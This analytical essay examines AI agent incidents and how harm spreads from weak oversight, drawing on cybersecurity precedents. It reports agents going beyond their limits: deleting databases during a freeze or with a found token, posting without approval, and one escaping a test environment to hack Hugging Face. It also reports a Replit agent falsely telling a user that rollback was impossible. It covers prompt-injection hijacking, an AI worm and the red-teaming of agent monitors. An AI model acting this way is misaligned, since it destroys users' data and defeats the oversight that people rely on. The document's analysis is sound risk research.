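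In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, the agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee acted on the advice, which gave employees unauthorized access to systems containing sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. The exposure set off a security alert, which Meta rated at its second-highest level. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

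The agent's only unauthorized action was to post a message, and the breach did not happen until a person followed the advice in it. Requiring approval for the post would have helped only if the engineer had noticed that the advice was wrong.

Amazon's cloud business had a failure in December 2025. The Standard carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let the company's Kiro agent change a system, that the agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, and that customers could not use the system properly for 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role and argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The failure affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Both accounts can be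 true, because an agent can do this kind of damage only if somebody has given it too much access.

The most serious case involved OpenAI, a leading developer. In July 2026, one of its agents escaped from a closed-off environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). In August, OpenAI published its findings and its planned improvements to security and monitoring in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

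### Failures at smaller companies

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged the deletion but wrongly told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

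In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's database, which was hosted by Railway. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer and used it to delete the database. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Crane wrote in a post, copied on Readwise, that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

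In October 2026, the Swedish television producer Mastiff lost the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Swedish newspaper's report that this happened after Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server. The broadcaster's program director denies that an agent acted independently and blames human error. The backup did not work. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and the broadcaster has postponed it to 2027.

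### What money bought

Money did not prevent the failures at Meta, Amazon or OpenAI. At both Amazon and PocketOS, the immediate weakness was that somebody had given an agent more access than its task required, or had left that access within its reach. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that customers could easily pick the broadest one by mistake. Crane had not known that a token created for routine work on web addresses could also delete databases.

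Recovery depended more on the supplier than on the deployer's size. Lemkin recovered the data through a function built into Replit's product, and PocketOS recovered its data because Railway keeps emergency copies for all customers. Mastiff relied on its own backup and lost its edit.

Some remedies work only for companies with enough staff. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which a company with one engineer cannot do. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them through its website, and it extended the delay to deletions requested by software. The change protects all of Railway's customers, including those unaware of the PocketOS incident.

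Large companies run more agents than small ones, so none of this shows that they oversee agents as badly. Suppose that each year one agent in 10,000 causes a failure serious enough to make the news. A company with 10,000 agents would have one such failure a year, while a firm with 10 agents would have one every 1,000 years. If better oversight cut the large company's failure rate to a tenth of that, it would still make the news 100 times as often as the small firm.

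### Which failures become public

Public records miss most failures that nobody notices or wants to discuss. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces an article from a technology news site. The OECD's similar monitor uses AI to summarize news reports. Its entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the incident to a tool called OpenClaw, but The Information describes the tool as an in-house product similar to OpenClaw.

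A failure therefore usually has to interest a journalist before it enters a database. The failures at Meta and Amazon became public through internal documents or people who talked to reporters. Lemkin and Crane described theirs to a large audience on X. A dentist in Lima whose agent deletes the appointment book doesn't have a large audience, and no reporter covers the dental office. Databases that rely on English-language news will also miss many incidents reported only in the local press.

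The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 failures in each of two countries. In the first, deployers notice 50% of the failures, 10% of those become known outside the organization, and the English-language press covers 50% of those, which leaves 25 on record. In the second, the shares are 10%, 5% and 10%, and the expected number on record is 0.5. The first country would appear to have 50 times as many failures. Few reports from a country may therefore mean that few people there are looking for failures.

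Some failures are harder to notice than others. A missing database is hard to overlook, but the Hong Kong mailing produced well-written emails and no error message. A firm might learn of such a mistake only if a recipient complained. Companies also dispute whether AI was to blame. When the Financial Times linked outages on Amazon's shopping site to AI-written code, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it.

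Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from a high count, but 188 cases are enough to show that accidents go beyond a few famous examples. The count can't show which kinds of organizations are more prone to accidents without the number of agents each kind uses.

### Mirai and the price of a cheap camera

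Infected computers often contact other machines to try to infect them, so researchers can measure infections without waiting for victims to report them. As a result, there is much better evidence about whether one party's weak protection harms others in cybersecurity than there is for AI agents.

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the infections by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, where any incoming connection was suspicious. At its peak, Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices. In a count from September 2016, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets were in the United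 States.

*rIoT*, a 2018 study from the University of California, Berkeley (Fong, Hepler and colleagues), estimated that an attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website cost the owners of the devices used in it about $13.50 each in electricity and internet traffic. Krebs's site was offline for days. In October 2016 a larger attack hit Dyn, a company that directed traffic for many popular websites, and the security ratings firm BitSight estimated that about 8% of the domains using Dyn left it afterward. An owner who would lose $13.50 has almost no reason to spend an hour securing a camera, even if many such cameras together can take a company offline.

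The Mirai botnet is the clearest precedent for harm that starts in poorer countries and reaches richer ones. But manufacturers had chosen the passwords it exploited, and infections clustered where vulnerable brands sold well, so owners' carelessness only partly explains where infections occurred. Internet providers also made a difference. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) used the sources of spam to find infected computers worldwide and traced about half of them to the networks of 50 providers.

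An internet provider can get customers to remove infections they would not deal with on their own. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a provider that cut off customers with Mirai infections until they dealt with the problem. Within two weeks, 92% of the infections were gone. Emails alone made no measurable difference. But 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who received no warning, so the cutoff accounts for only part of the 92%.

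### WannaCry, NotPetya and small suppliers

WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself between Windows computers, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Of these, 37 had infected computers. The other 44 were disrupted partly because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution.

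The hospitals paid for the repairs, but much of the harm from their poor protection fell on patients, who had no say in that protection. The health service identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated that the total was over 19,000.

Harm can also start at a small supplier. In 2013, attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating contractor and stole data on 40 million payment cards. The breach cost Target $292 million before insurance, and trade groups for banks and credit unions put the cost of replacing cards at more than $200 million. These sums overlap because Target later compensated some banks. The contractor's weakness was only part of the cause, since Target's monitoring software had raised alarms that nobody acted on in time.

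A more damaging attack began in June 2017 at a small Ukrainian company that made accounting software. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence hid malware called NotPetya in the software's updates, and it spread from offices in Ukraine to multinational companies such as the shipping group Maersk. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) studied the effects on companies that bought from the firms NotPetya hit. The initial drop in profits grew about fourfold as it spread to these customers, so most of the measured loss fell outside the firms that were hit directly.

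These cases are famous because they were unusually bad, so we can learn little from them about how often weak protection harms others. More broadly, Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 30% of the breaches it examined involved an outside party, such as a supplier, up from 15% a year earlier. These outside parties include large software companies as well as small contractors, so 30% is an upper limit on the share due to small suppliers.

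### Hijacked agents

An attacker who takes over an agent can use its access against other people, as Mirai's operators used cameras. The agent's messages also come from an address that recipients trust. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two weaknesses that security researchers found in 2025. Instructions hidden in a web page could direct Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to steal login details, and an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out the user's files. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

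In those two examples, the victim was the agent's own user. To spread like WannaCry, an attack would have to make each agent pass it on. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that this is possible in a test environment, where an email assistant read a malicious message and copied it into its replies.

Such an attack grows if each hijacked agent takes over more than one other on average. Suppose a hijacked agent writes to 200 contacts, vulnerable agents read 5% of those messages, and a fifth of those agents obey. Each hijacked agent then takes over two more, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles every round. A default limit of 20 contacts per agent would reduce the average from two to 0.2, and the attack would die out.

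Without that limit, fully protecting just over half of the agents would also stop the spread, if messages went to agents at random. Protecting only large deployers' agents would fail if those deployers ran less than half of the agents that receive such messages.

This route is becoming more serious as agents gain the power to act. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

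### Errors that pass from one firm to another

The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS had not chosen the agent that deleted its database, but they had to cope with the 30-hour outage. The Swedish broadcaster likewise lost its season because a company it had hired made a mistake. In both cases the harm reached only direct customers, and the supplier's failure was obvious to them.

A wrong figure is harder to catch than an outage. If a small supplier's agent puts the wrong bank account on an invoice and the customer's agent pays it, both agents may fail to raise an alarm, because each has done what it normally does. The customer can protect itself by having a person confirm any change of account, but it has to know to do this and accept slower payments. This is a weakest-link case only if the customer trusts whatever its supplier sends without checking.

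NotPetya shows that losses can grow as they move along a supply chain, but those losses came from factories and ports that stopped working. A mistaken invoice would usually do less damage, and companies have long experience correcting such errors when people make them. A greater concern is that thousands of firms using the same model could make the same mistake at once.

### Misuse of open-weight models

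Better oversight at small organizations would do little to stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, since the criminal doesn't want it overseen. The developer's decision to release the model and the ability of the police to find the person using it matter more. Either safeguard can fail. For example, a fraudster in a country with no cybercrime unit can write to victims anywhere.

Mirai, code for hijacking cameras, offers a partial parallel. Its author published the code in September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 separate groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Once the code was public, stopping one operator did not stop the others. Unlike Mirai, a capable model needs expensive computers. If criminals rent them from a cloud company, the company might notice. Local oversight would matter more if criminals ran the models on machines stolen from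 organizations that don't watch their systems.

### Failures that nobody reports

When a small firm doesn't notice or report a failure, its supplier may not learn that the product is faulty, leaving other customers exposed. If each victim has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw in a way that leads to a repair, an average of 10 customers will suffer before the repair. If the chance is 1%, the average is 100.

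Railway changed its deletion policy within days of Crane's complaint. Crane could reach the company's chief executive in ten minutes and had an audience the company could not ignore. A clinic in Dakar with the same problem might have messaged a support desk and given up. Uneven capacity can therefore leave a flaw unfixed for everyone, including large deployers, unless the supplier finds it by other means.

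| Route | What would show that weak local oversight harms others | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | Investigators repeatedly trace attacks on outsiders to agents without basic limits | Attackers take over closely watched agents about as often |
| Errors passed between firms | Insurance claims or joint logs trace losses to a partner's unmonitored agent | The receiving firms catch nearly all errors before acting on them |
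| Open-weight misuse | Criminals often run models on computers hijacked from small organizations | They nearly always use their own or rented computers |
| Unreported failures | Random inspections find flaws that have harmed many firms but that suppliers do not know about | Suppliers find most flaws in their own records first |

### The case that developers matter most

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk would give local oversight a low priority, because the most capable models exist inside a few companies before anyone else can use them. If such a model escaped control or helped someone build a weapon, monitoring at accounting firms would make no difference. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in a developer's own test, so no deployer, large or small, could have stopped it.

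Developers also have the most influence over agents that other people run, because a safeguard built into a hosted model protects every customer. In such a best-shot case, it would be wasteful to train millions of small deployers to catch failures that a few hundred engineers could prevent in the model. Even with open-weight models, the developer decides whether to release the weights, and nobody can reverse a release.

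Suppose a million small deployers each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $10,000. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and better local oversight that prevented half of it would save $50 million. If leading developers together had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and reducing that chance by a tenth would save $100 million. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the same proportional cut would save only $1 million. Nobody can measure such a small probability well, so the comparison depends heavily on judgment.

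WannaCry supports part of this case. Its most dangerous component was the attack tool it used to spread, which the US National Security Agency, one of the best-resourced organizations in the world, had developed and then lost control of. A single researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, which protected even organizations that had taken no precautions.

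But the patch had been available for two months, and the organizations that had installed it were safe from that method of attack. Better protection at the source or at the hospitals could have prevented much of the damage. Protection depends more on the developer when agents are hosted, while open-weight models that organizations run themselves are closer to Windows in 2017, because a better version helps only those who switch to it.

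The case for putting developers first is therefore convincing for failures that begin inside a developer and strong for known attacks on hosted agents, but weak for everyday harm that depends on local permissions and rules. For example, Anthropic trained the model behind PocketOS's agent, but the token was on the user's computer and Railway's system accepted it. A delay on deletion would have been the most reliable safeguard against the loss, and neither the developer nor the small deployer controlled it.
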